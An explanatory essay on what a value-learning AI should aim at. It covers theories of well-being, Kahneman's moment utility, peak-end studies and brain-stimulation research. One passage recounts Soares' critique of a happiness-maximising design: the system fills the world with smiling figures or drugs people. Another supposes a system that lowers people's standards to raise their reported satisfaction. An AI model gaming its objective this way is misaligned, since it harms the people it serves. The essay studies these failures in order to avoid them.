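# Momentary brain states or a fulfilling life: what should an AI that learns human values aim at?

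## What a system that learns human values could be aiming at

Value learning is the attempt to build an AI system that infers from evidence what people value, instead of starting from a fixed goal. Suppose such a system watches a man who smokes a packet of cigarettes a day. He enjoys each cigarette, but he also wishes he had quit years ago, and most evenings he says so. The system has a record of everything he buys and says, and perhaps of his brain activity. What should it learn about his values?

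A model might predict the smoker's behaviour very well and still miss what he values. He smokes twenty times a day and likes it, so the obvious inference is that he values smoking, but *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a similar smoker to show how that inference can go wrong. Part of the problem is defining human values. According to the LessWrong entry *Value learning*, Daniel Dewey proposed value learning in a 2011 paper because he thought that a machine built simply to maximise rewards could diverge from what people care about. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, complained that none of the approaches suggested by then, some of them older than Dewey's paper, had satisfactorily defined human values.

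Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes six things that an AI might follow, and the smoker's case shows how most of them differ. An assistant that follows his instructions orders another carton when he asks for one. One that follows his intentions also recognises that he means his usual brand. One that follows his revealed preferences, the preferences his behaviour shows, restocks the cupboard before he asks. His informed preferences, those he would have if he were rational and knew the facts, probably favour quitting, though Gabriel points out that a rational and well-informed person can still want something harmful. An assistant that serves his well-being considers his lungs and friendships as well as his mood. One that follows values does what it morally ought to do, as judged by the person or the society, so it also has to consider the people who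 breathe his smoke.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) observes that a learned reward function can represent any of the six goals, depending on how the system learns it, so calling the goal a "reward" does not settle which one a designer has chosen. This ambiguity has persisted. Li (2026) reports in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that most widely used AI systems still rest on the assumption that fitting people's preferences is enough to fit their values.

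### Target and evidence

The target is what the system should promote. Evidence is a separate signal from which the system can learn about the target, such as the smoker's purchases, his evening complaints or a reading from his brain. Preference elicitation is the deliberate collection of evidence by getting people to reveal what they want through choices, ratings, questions or discussion. Developers of chat assistants do this on a large scale in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly or prefer.

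Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave the distinction a mathematical form. They treat every piece of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody laid the options out. A person who switches off a robot could have done nothing, so the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do had a low reward. In the simpler version of their model, the probability that a person picks option c from the set C is

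P(c | r, C) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

Here r is the hidden reward function that the system is trying to learn. The function ψ maps each option to the course of events it stands for, and β measures how closely the person's choices track the reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. The system then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the choices it has seen to the reward functions that would make them likely.

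If the smoker lights up on nine occasions out of ten and β is 1, the best-fitting reward for smoking exceeds the reward for abstaining by ln 9, or about 2.2, and the tenth occasion counts as noise. His complaints are also evidence, since he chose those words over others, but they suggest that abstaining has the higher reward. A system that fits a single reward function to both has to treat some of what he does or some of what he says as error.

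Evans and his co-authors model the error as systematic. Their model includes hyperbolic discounting, in which a person multiplies the value of an outcome at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means steeper discounting. Suppose a smoker has k = 1, and a cigarette brings him a pleasure worth 2 at once and a harm worth 10 nine days later. Today the pleasure counts as 2 and the harm as 10/10 = 1, so he smokes. When he thinks about a cigarette thirty days from now, the pleasure counts as 2/31, about 0.06, and the harm as 10/40, or 0.25, so he plans to abstain. When the thirtieth day comes, he smokes again, so the same values and the same bias produce both his habit and his wish to quit.

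Evans and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated agent that chose a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, while a model without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts. In a separate experiment, 120 people who read similar episodes gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved temptation. This support is modest, because 0.59 is not far above even and the participants had already seen the agent favour the café. The experiment does suggest that the model's inferences about other people are roughly like those that people make.

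The model also treats the smoker's discounting as a bias and his long view as what he really wants, though no data required that choice. Gabriel makes the general point that correcting observed preferences requires a standard that the observations don't supply. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even a rule favouring simpler explanations cannot exclude the bizarre hypothesis that people act to frustrate their own preferences. The designer therefore cannot settle what the system should aim at by gathering more evidence about the smoker.

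### Horizon and extent

Sorting the candidate targets into momentary brain states and long-term, life-wide goods combines two separate dimensions, horizon and extent. Horizon is the length of time over which one judges a state or an outcome. Extent is how much of the world a category covers, such as part of a brain, a whole person, or a person with their relationships and surroundings. A target of any extent can have a short or long horizon, so dividing each dimension in two gives four combinations.

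| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **Part of a brain** | A pleasure response: the enjoyment as he inhales | A lasting recovered brain state: years after quitting, his brain no longer produces the craving |
| **A person and their surroundings** | A want satisfied now: he wanted a cigarette and he has one | A fulfilling life: health, work, friends and projects, over decades |

The want satisfied now belongs in the lower row because, although a want is in someone's head, its satisfaction depends on the world outside. A smoker who wants a cigarette gets what he wants only if he has one, and a drug that abolished the craving would remove the want without satisfying it. The recovered brain state, by contrast, is in the head and lasts for years, and a man could have it while living alone in a cell. Lasting recovery may therefore be an acceptable target to someone who objects to pleasure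 because it is fleeting, but it doesn't address the objection that pleasure leaves out the rest of the world.

In everyday language, "happiness" usually refers to a short-lived feeling of contentment, while philosophers often apply the word to a whole life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes this difference. It also raises the possibility that a life which starts badly and improves is better than one which starts well and declines, even if both contain the same total of good. If so, judging a whole life requires more than adding up how good each part of it is.

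The time horizon also causes a technical problem. Standard reward functions are Markovian, which means they score each step by the state of the world at that step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list among the limits of these functions that they cannot express preferences about how things unfold over time. Whether someone has stayed off cigarettes for ten years, for example, is a fact about their history. A designer can make the reward depend on history, but has to choose to do so.

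### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good for a person in itself, not just as a means to something else. They usually sort theories of well-being into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Some critics reject this classification, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* proposes a more expansive one, but Parfit's terms remain standard in most of the debate.

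Hedonism holds that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, a pleasure's worth depends on its duration and intensity, so the smoker's thousands of small enjoyments are weighed against whatever suffering the habit brings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known objection, in which someone must choose between eighty years of very fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster that feels a faint pleasure for as long as they like. On Bentham's view, the oyster's life is the better choice if it is long enough, but many people say they would refuse it at any length. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are of higher quality than others. His critics reply that if something besides pleasantness makes those pleasures better, the theory is no longer hedonism.

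Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true, which depends on the world as well as the person's brain. The smoker's desires conflict, because he wants to smoke and also wants to be someone who does not. Parfit's formula is based on what would best fulfil a person's desires throughout their life, which favours the longer view but does not specify how to weigh the two desires. Gabriel adds that people in poor circumstances often learn to want less, so satisfying their desires may give them too little. Sotala notes that "liking" and "wanting" are distinct processes in the brain, and suggests that a value learner should give priority to what people like, because wanting without liking resembles compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture, and it does not resolve the case of a smoker who likes every cigarette.

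Objective list theories hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or desire them. Gabriel's examples include physical health, education, autonomy and social relationships, and he thinks people disagree fairly little about the core of such a list. He may be right about the items, but agreement on their weights seems less likely. For example, an assistant that hid a smoker's cigarettes would protect the smoker's health but restrict their autonomy.

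Robert Nozick's experience machine, from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, is the most famous argument against hedonism. The machine can give you any experiences you choose, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Inside, you would not know that it was an illusion. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life and expects you to refuse, because you want to do these things, not just experience doing them. In the terms used above, the horizon is a whole lifetime, but the extent is only the inside of a head. If refusing is reasonable, a target made only of experiences leaves something out, however long they last.

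In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky says he wants a life that really is challenging and would not settle for the feeling of one. A hedonist can answer that this refusal shows what people want, which may differ from what is good for them. In the forum discussion *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, one contributor proposes that brain circuits tend to survive if they steer a person away from situations that would make those circuits useless, and that this is why people recoil from direct stimulation of their reward circuitry. That is speculation, but if it were right, people would recoil whether or not the stimulation was bad for them, so their recoil would not be evidence that it is bad.

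### Whether the target is one real thing

A value learner has to find its target in the data, and that is easier if the target is a natural kind. A natural kind is a grouping that reflects how the world is organised, so that knowing some features of a member lets one predict others. Carbon is an uncontroversial example. Someone who knows that an atom has six protons can predict that it will usually form four bonds and that it can burn to make carbon dioxide. "Things that weigh more than a kilogram" is a clear grouping, but knowing that something belongs to it lets one predict almost nothing else about it.

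A system can lose track of even a simple physical goal when its model of the world changes. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines programmers who train a system to make diamond, using examples labelled by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four others. The system later adopts a better physics, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. It may then find no "carbon atoms" in its model and become indifferent between almost all outcomes, unless it can work out that the labels referred to nuclei with six protons.

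The candidates for human value are less uniform than a natural kind such as carbon. An old objection to hedonism is that the pleasures of eating hamburgers, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo share no common feeling, and so may not be one kind of thing. A fulfilling life looks even more varied. It might still be a single kind if it is a homeostatic property cluster, whose features occur together because they sustain one another, or a natural abstraction, a concept so useful for prediction that many different learning systems would form it. Neither finding would show that it is worth promoting, since harmful things such as nicotine addiction may well be natural kinds too.

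### Four questions for any target

Anyone who proposes a target for value learning has four questions to answer. What is the target, over what time horizon, and how broad is it? Is it one real thing that a learner could discover, or several things under one name? How would anyone measure it or elicit it from people? And what would happen if a very capable system pursued it as hard as it could?

The last question matters because a target can look harmless until a system optimises it. Soares discusses Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a simple recogniser to detect happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then build an intelligent machine to bring about as much detected happiness as possible. Smiles are decent evidence of happiness in ordinary life, where nearly everything that smiles is a person. But Soares argues that the machine would do best by manufacturing huge numbers of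 animated figures that take few resources to make and set off the recogniser. The goal rewards the number of happy-looking things but doesn't specify their size or moral worth, so the machine can push both to extremes. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

Soares doubts that patches would help. If the designers insist on real humans, the machine may drug them, and if the designers forbid drugs, it may manipulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. The animated figures fail on every theory of well-being, because nobody is there to benefit. Direct stimulation is a harder case, because someone who thinks the target is a fulfilling life will also consider it a failure, but a consistent hedonist would first need to know how pleasant it was and how long it lasted.

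## Measuring a life by adding up its moments

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, wanted to measure how pleasant an experience is and how long it lasts. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) defines the total utility of an episode as the sum of how good or bad it feels at each moment. The paper calls the feeling at a single moment instant utility, and Kahneman later called it moment utility. An episode can be as short as a medical procedure, and in principle the same sum could cover a whole life.

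Most economists infer utility from choices instead. To show what this can miss, Kahneman and his co-authors describe a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He gasps each time, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and doesn't care which toaster he uses. A value learner that relied only on his choice of toaster would rate both as equally good for him.

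The proposal is narrower than Bentham's hedonism. It applies only where someone has already decided, as a separate value judgement, that experience is a relevant standard, and it is not meant to cover every human outcome. Choosing between toasters is an easy case, but a whole life is much harder, and most of the later disagreement is about whether adding up moments can measure one.

### From moments to a total

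Let u(t) be moment utility at time t, with zero for a neutral feeling, positive numbers for pleasant feelings and negative numbers for unpleasant ones. The total utility of an episode that lasts from time 0 to time T is

U = ∫₀ᵀ v(u(t)) dt

The function v turns ratings into amounts that can be added. It gives zero for a neutral feeling and never falls as the feeling improves. It is needed because pain rated 8 need not be twice as bad as pain rated 4. Suppose one person has one minute of pain at 8 and another has three minutes at 3. Adding the raw ratings minute by minute gives 8 and 9, so the longer pain is slightly worse. If the badness of pain grows with the square of the rating, the totals are 64 and 27, and the shorter pain is more than twice as bad. Someone has to judge how to weigh intensity against duration before the formula can rank the two episodes.

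Kahneman and colleagues prove that the formula follows from three assumptions and a technical continuity condition. The first assumption is that adding a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its total unchanged. The second is that improving the feeling at any moment never lowers the total. The third is that replacing part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after.

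The total takes the form of a sum mainly because of the replacement assumption. If the episode is divided into equal slots of time and the value of each slot is independent of what surrounds it, the total must be a sum with one term per slot. The assumption about neutral stretches then means that a burst of pleasure with neutral time around it is worth the same in any slot, so every slot has the same function v. As the slots become shorter, the sum becomes the integral. The total therefore depends only on the time spent at each level of feeling, not on the order of the moments. If raising the rating by one point for an hour also always adds the same value, v is a straight line and the total is the area under the curve.

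The authors treat moments as independent while accepting that activities depend on one another. An afternoon walk is worth more to someone who has spent the morning at a computer than to someone who has spent it playing tennis. The walk feels better after the computer, so its moment utility is higher, and the sum already includes the difference. For the same reason, u(t) has to include every effect of memory and anticipation on the present, such as dread, relief, boredom and pride. The authors' example of a safari in Kenya includes the slide shows and storytelling afterwards, which suggests how hard it can be to say where an episode ends.

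The formula also leaves out discounting, which is part of why the smoker smokes. Suppose he spends 100 minutes a day enjoying cigarettes at a level of +3 and 500 minutes in a mild craving at −1. If v is linear, his day totals 300 − 500 = −200, because the craving is a third as intense as the pleasure but lasts five times as long. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that addicts who do not regret their addiction give too little weight to duration.

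### What people remember

People seem to neglect duration when they look back. Remembered utility is how good or bad a person judges a past episode to have been. The best-known evidence that it differs from the sum of the episode's moments comes from Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. They asked 32 male students to hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, each student held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds and then kept it there for another 30 while the experimenters secretly warmed the water to about 15 °C, which is still painful but less so for most people. Half the students did the long trial first. After both trials, the experimenters told the students that a third was coming and let them choose which of the two to repeat.

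Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long trial, though it contained all the pain of the short one and more. The students had used a dial to rate their discomfort continuously from 0 to 14. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points during the extra half-minute, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 split almost evenly. In a replication without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so reporting pain as it happened cannot explain the result.

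Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer but did not use that knowledge. One muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense". In unpublished experiments that Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe, people who compared two such records side by side almost always picked the shorter one. This supports treating the students' choice as a mistake, since people abandon it when they can see what they are choosing.

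Kahneman and his co-authors explained the results with the peak-end rule, according to which people judge an episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last moments. A related finding, duration neglect, is that an episode's length has little or no effect of its own on the judgement. Two invented pain records show how far a judgement that follows the rule can differ from a sum. Each number is the pain during one minute, from 0 to 10.

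| | Minute 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum | Average | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Record A** | 2 | 5 | 8 | 7 | – | – | 22 | 5.5 | (8 + 7)/2 = 7.5 |
| **Record B** | 2 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 28 | 4.7 | (8 + 2)/2 = 5 |

Record B is worse on the sum but better on the peak-end average. B is A plus two more painful minutes, so the sum ranks B as worse for any choice of v that counts those minutes as bad. The ordinary average in the table also favours B. Someone who remembered the average pain perfectly would therefore still prefer the longer ordeal, so a preference like the students' does not by itself prove that people use the peak and the end.

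Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in a 1996 study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. Patients reported their pain every minute. According to the summary in *Back to Bentham?*, their later ratings of the whole procedure correlated at 0.67 with the peak-end average but only 0.03 with duration, even though the examinations varied widely in length around a mean of 23 minutes.

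Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tested whether doctors could improve patients' memories of the procedure by making it longer. They randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Clinicians opened the envelope with the assignment only at the final stage, and patients never learned which version they had.

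| | Ordinary procedure | Prolonged procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the final three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The patients who had the prolonged version remembered less discomfort, as the researchers had predicted. Whether it affected their return rates is less certain. The difference over a median follow-up of 5.3 years could have been due to chance, and became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' history, the reason for the examination and its findings.

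The trial is also weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people will accept more pain. Average duration differed by less than a minute between the two groups, and multiplying average pain by average duration gives about 99 for the ordinary procedure and 97 for the prolonged one. This crude estimate of total pain suggests that the extra pain was too small to detect against the ordinary variation between patients. Remembered discomfort also correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with either peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) alone.

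*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a later review, reached a similar conclusion. It combined 174 effect sizes and found a strong correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end average and people's summary judgements. The overall average did about equally well, so the peak-end rule has no clear advantage over it. Duration neglect looks well established, since duration had essentially no effect.

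A system that aimed at how people remember their experiences would act differently from one that aimed at the sum of their moments. The first could improve its score by adding mild discomfort to the end of every painful procedure. The second, if it minimised the pain of each procedure separately, would stop as early as possible. If it instead summed moments over a whole life, it might also add the extra discomfort, because a patient who remembers a colonoscopy as bearable may come back for another, which may find a cancer in time.

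### Sampling ordinary life

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would continuously record how much pleasure a person was feeling. People can't rate their feelings continuously all day, so researchers have looked for practical substitutes. The most direct is experience sampling, in which a beeper or phone asks people at unpredictable times how they feel at that moment. If the prompts are random, the average of the answers estimates the average over all waking hours, and multiplying by the number of hours estimates the total. Seven prompts a day for a week produce 49 answers. If a person's answers typically vary by 2.1 points around their mean, the standard error of the average is 2.1/√49, or 0.3 points. The true uncertainty is larger, since answers given close together tend to be alike.

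Kahneman and four colleagues introduced a less intrusive method in 2004, the day reconstruction method. People divide the previous day into episodes and write down when each began and ended, what they were doing and how they felt. Researchers can then weight each feeling by its duration. They can also use the U-index, which avoids adding up intensities by measuring the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling is unpleasant. Someone awake for 16 hours who spends two in a miserable commute and one in an argument has a U-index of 3/16, or about 19%. The index does not require a choice of v, but it counts an hour of irritation the same as an hour of agony.

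*Measuring Experienced Utility in the Context of Health Economic Evaluation* describes an option that would take less effort, which is to ask people to rate only the peak and the end of an episode. But these ratings leave out how long the episode lasted, so they build duration neglect into the measurement. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, since people can often answer both questions well even if they combine the answers badly.

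People may remember ordinary days more fairly than painful procedures. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research that used day reconstruction in three national samples. In that research, the duration-weighted average of people's feelings best predicted how they judged the day, and how the day ended hardly mattered. The paper also describes evidence that the influence of an event's peak and end fades over weeks, as people rely more on general knowledge about the event.

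All these methods assume that pleasantness is one thing that people can rate on a scale. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin compare it to temperature. Hot and cold feel different, but there is a recognisable neutral point between them, and they think the same is true of pleasure and distress. Different people's ratings of sugar solutions and electric shocks also rise in similar ways as the stimulus gets stronger. In the colonoscopy study, an observer watched 53 patients and estimated their discomfort every minute. These estimates predicted the patients' later judgements, with a correlation of 0.71.

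This is reasonable evidence that simple pleasures and pains have a common scale, but weaker evidence that the enjoyment of opera belongs on that scale too. The paper also concedes that the scale probably shifts between radically different situations, such as a person's experience as a baby and as an adult. That is a small problem for comparing two medical procedures, but a larger one for a lifetime total, which has to add a baby's experiences to an adult's.

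### Income, mood and life evaluation

If moments and overall judgements always rose and fell together, a value learner could use whichever was easier to collect. Researchers have mainly tested whether they do by looking at income. *Behavioral economics*, an article about investors, cites Kahneman's distinction between being happy in your life (momentary experience) and being happy about your life. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton published a study of Americans in which the two seemed to respond differently to income. According to *The Money Buffer Effect in China*, people's evaluation of their lives kept rising with income, while their emotional well-being rose with the logarithm of income but stopped rising at about $75,000 a year. A logarithmic relationship means that each doubling of income brings the same gain, so without the plateau, going from $25,000 to $50,000 would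 help as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000.

The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth challenged the plateau in 2021. He used a phone app to ask roughly 33,000 employed American adults at random moments how they felt, and collected more than 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale. Both kinds of happiness kept rising with income well past $75,000. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* notes that the participants in this kind of study had selected themselves, and that several other analyses, including one of a large American time-use survey, found no relationship between income and daily happiness.

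Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why they disagreed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party. In their joint 2023 paper, they reanalysed Killingsworth's data separately for people with different levels of happiness. As Rohrer and Wenz (2024) summarise it in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, happiness rose with income at every level up to $100,000, and beyond that it no longer rose significantly among the least happy. The joint paper traced the 2010 plateau to Kahneman and Deaton's use of yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had smiled or laughed a lot. Most people at moderate incomes already say yes to such questions, so their answers stay the same if they become happier.

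Rohrer and Wenz object to the further conclusion that more money relieves the suffering of the unhappy only up to $100,000. The data are from different people at each income, so the least happy low earners are not the same people as the least happy high earners. A man who ranks near the bottom in happiness among low earners might rank in the middle among higher earners if his income rose. The causal conclusion requires assuming that people keep roughly the same happiness rank as their incomes change, and that income and happiness have no common causes that distort the comparison.

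Newer data also cast doubt on the idea that mood and life evaluation generally diverge. *Economic development and emotional well-being* followed 33 European countries over time and found that higher national income was associated with better emotional well-being as well as higher life satisfaction, though it does not claim that growth caused the improvement. It suggests that earlier studies found weak links between income and emotional well-being partly because they measured emotion poorly.

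The income studies are therefore weaker evidence for a split than they appeared in 2010, but they do show how a value learner could be misled. A system that had learned from the yes-or-no questions might have concluded that extra income above $75,000 did nothing for people's experience, when the questions could not record any further improvement.

### Happy moments or a satisfying life

By the time of these disputes, Kahneman had changed his mind about the target. In his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* he wrote that he no longer thought well-being could consist only of experience, because people's goals so strongly affect what they do and how they feel about it. He also rejected the opposite view, that only people's judgements of their lives count, and said that an adequate account must include both experience and judgements. In a 2018 conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen he put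 more weight on the judgements. He said that people do not seem to want to maximise happy moments, and that they want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives.

A hedonist can reply, as with the experience machine, that people can be mistaken in what they want, as the students were when they wanted to repeat the longer trial. Kahneman's change of view still matters because *Back to Bentham?* had always relied on a separate judgement that experience was the right standard, and he came to doubt that people make that judgement about whole lives.

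Life satisfaction also has problems as a target. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, points out that some people are very hard to satisfy, and it seems odd to say their lives must be going badly however much pleasure, friendship and achievement they contain. Others never assess their lives, and on a strict version of the life-satisfaction theory they would have no level of well-being at all. Framing and comparisons with other people also easily sway how people judge their lives.

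Raibley adds that a person can raise their life satisfaction by lowering their standards. For a capable system that aimed at reported satisfaction, lowering people's standards might be easier than improving their circumstances. A judgement of satisfaction is also a state of mind that may last only as long as it takes to answer a question, even though it is about a whole life. On this kind of theory, a life's value can change sharply from one moment to the next.

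### The shape of a life

In his 1991 essay *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher J. David Velleman argues that an improving life can be better than a declining one with the same total of momentary well-being. If he is right, adding up moments is the wrong way to measure a life, because the sum ignores their order.

Giving later moments more weight would not save the formula from Velleman's best example. One couple has ten unhappy years of marriage and then twenty happy ones because they worked through their troubles. Another person has ten equally unhappy years, divorces, and then has twenty equally happy years with someone else. If each bad year is worth −2 and each good year +3, both lives come to −20 + 60 = 40 over the thirty years. The good and bad years also come in the same order, so no weighting by time can separate the two lives. Velleman says the repaired marriage is still the better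 outcome because the early struggle contributed to the later happiness and was not simply wasted.

He concludes that how well someone is doing at a moment and how well their life goes over time are separate values, and that one cannot calculate either from the other. He thinks a cow has only good and bad moments, because it cannot think of its life as a whole.

Hedonists can reply that the moments in these examples are not really equal. A couple who saved their marriage will probably look back with pride, while the divorced person may feel regret, and both feelings belong in u(t). Kahneman and his co-authors gave this answer about the afternoon walk. It explains why the repaired marriage would usually be better. But Velleman stipulates that the feelings are the same, so the reply works only if people cannot really imagine the case as he describes it.

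The hedonist might add that a life can make a better story without being better for the person who lives it. Raibley, who is not a hedonist, also holds that a life can have narrative unity, or even a kind of dark beauty, while going badly for the person living it. Our admiration for a life that improves over time is therefore weaker evidence that the life is higher in well-being. This does not settle the marriage case, where the person may care about the connection between the years for its own sake, not because it makes a better story.

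Hedonists can also question whether people judge whole lives well. Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi reported in 2001 that people rated a very happy life that ended suddenly as better than the same life with some extra, mildly pleasant years. Kahneman writes in his 2011 book that, to his surprise, the effect persisted even when each participant judged both versions in succession. Yet several more pleasant years at the end of a life seem unlikely to leave someone worse off. The judgement looks like the error in the cold-water experiment, except that here a direct comparison does not remove it.

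That result is a good reason to distrust a general preference for lives that end happily. It is a weaker objection to the example of the repaired marriage, because the two people in it have the same peaks, the same ending and the same number of years. A value learner that recorded only moments would have identical data from both lives, however often it sampled them. To tell them apart, it would need to know what the people had done and how the parts of their lives were connected.

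## Brain stimulation and the search for a state of feeling good

Experience sampling and day reconstruction both depend on people's ratings of their own feelings. If feeling good were a single brain state, a machine could measure it without asking anyone, much as Edgeworth imagined. A machine could also strengthen that state directly, without changing the rest of the person's life. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels at the time. In the 1950s, some researchers thought they had found the part of the brain that makes experiences feel good.

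### Self-stimulation in rats

James Olds, a psychologist then working in Montreal, released a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open field and gave it quarter-second bursts of current by pressing a hand-held button. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. Olds and Milner (1954) then reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* that rats would press a lever repeatedly to give themselves the current.

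In later experiments, rats pressed with particular vigour for stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres deep in the brain, according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*. *Dopamine and Beyond* reports that they will also choose it over food and water. In an early survey of 76 sites, rats worked for stimulation at 36 and avoided it at 11, so the electrode did not have to be in one exact spot.

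In *Self-stimulation of the brain* (1958), Olds concluded that different cells produce reward and punishment, and that each group partly inhibits the other. If so, pleasure and distress may be separate biological processes, even if people can place both on a single scale with a neutral point. Olds later wrote that many scientists had come to see the rewarding sites as the brain's counterparts of the good things in everyday life.

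If a rat picked the lever over food 99 times in 100, a value learner that relied on choices would infer that the current was far more rewarding than the food. That fairly summarizes the rat's behavior, but it leaves open what the current feels like, which the rat can't report.

### What people with electrodes felt

From the 1950s, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, implanted electrodes in patients with epilepsy, schizophrenia, depression and other conditions, and could ask them what the stimulation felt like. His *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two patients who could stimulate several parts of their own brains by pressing buttons, and concludes that people will press a button at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One man most often chose to stimulate a site that irritated him. He said the current brought him close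 to recalling a memory, and he kept pressing to try to recall it.

The case of a patient known as B-19 came closer to the popular idea of a pleasure electrode. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that he pressed his button about 1,500 times in three hours. Heath wrote that B-19 felt pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal. But these are Heath's descriptions, and he had a stake in the result. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) recounts that Heath was testing whether pleasurable stimulation would lead a gay man to have sex with a woman. The experiment is now notorious in the history of conversion therapy.

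*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) gives the fullest account of compulsive use. It describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. The stimulation also gave her erotic sensations, which grew stronger when she ran the device continuously at 75% of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength. The bursts never brought her to orgasm. At the worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get more current. She sometimes begged others to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back. In the last two years the report covers, she had frequent attacks of anxiety and was almost completely inactive.

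She enjoyed the sensations as well as craving them. But if we add up her moments as Kahneman does, the stimulation was good for her only if the arousal outweighed the anxiety and everything she gave up, and her pleas suggest that she didn't think it did. A system that inferred her values from her use of the dial would have given her more current.

Electrical stimulation of the brain can make people feel good. *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* describes two patients who reported euphoria when researchers stimulated the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion. One laughed and said he "could do this all day". Along with the pleasure, he saw green pastures and longed to go there. Stimulation can cause misery just as directly. In a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease, current delivered 2 mm below the site that relieved her symptoms caused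 a temporary acute depression.

The sites that produce the strongest pleasure may also differ from those Olds stimulated in rats. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* notes that Heath described sexual arousal in 54 patients after stimulating the septal region, but never orgasm. It links ecstasy to a different network that includes the amygdala, the hippocampus and part of the insula. It also notes that researchers still disagree about whether septal stimulation gives rats pleasure or only a craving for more.

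### Wanting without liking

Much of that disagreement stems from the work of Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan. In the 1980s he believed, like most of his colleagues, that the chemical messenger dopamine produced pleasure. This idea also seemed to explain self-stimulation, because stimulating many of the rewarding electrode sites activates the mesolimbic dopamine system, which runs from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens and other areas. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) describes the experiments that changed his mind.

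To test the idea, Berridge needed a measure of pleasure that did not depend on pursuit. Babies lick their lips and make rhythmic mouth movements when they taste something sweet, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. Apes and even rats make some of the same movements. Berridge's group put small amounts of flavoured liquid into rats' mouths and recorded these reactions, so a rat could show whether it liked the liquid without having to seek it. They then altered the rats' dopamine.

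Other researchers gave people drugs that block dopamine and asked them directly about their experience. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports the effects of injecting an opioid drug at different points in the rat's nucleus accumbens. Together, the experiments separate pursuing a reward from enjoying it.

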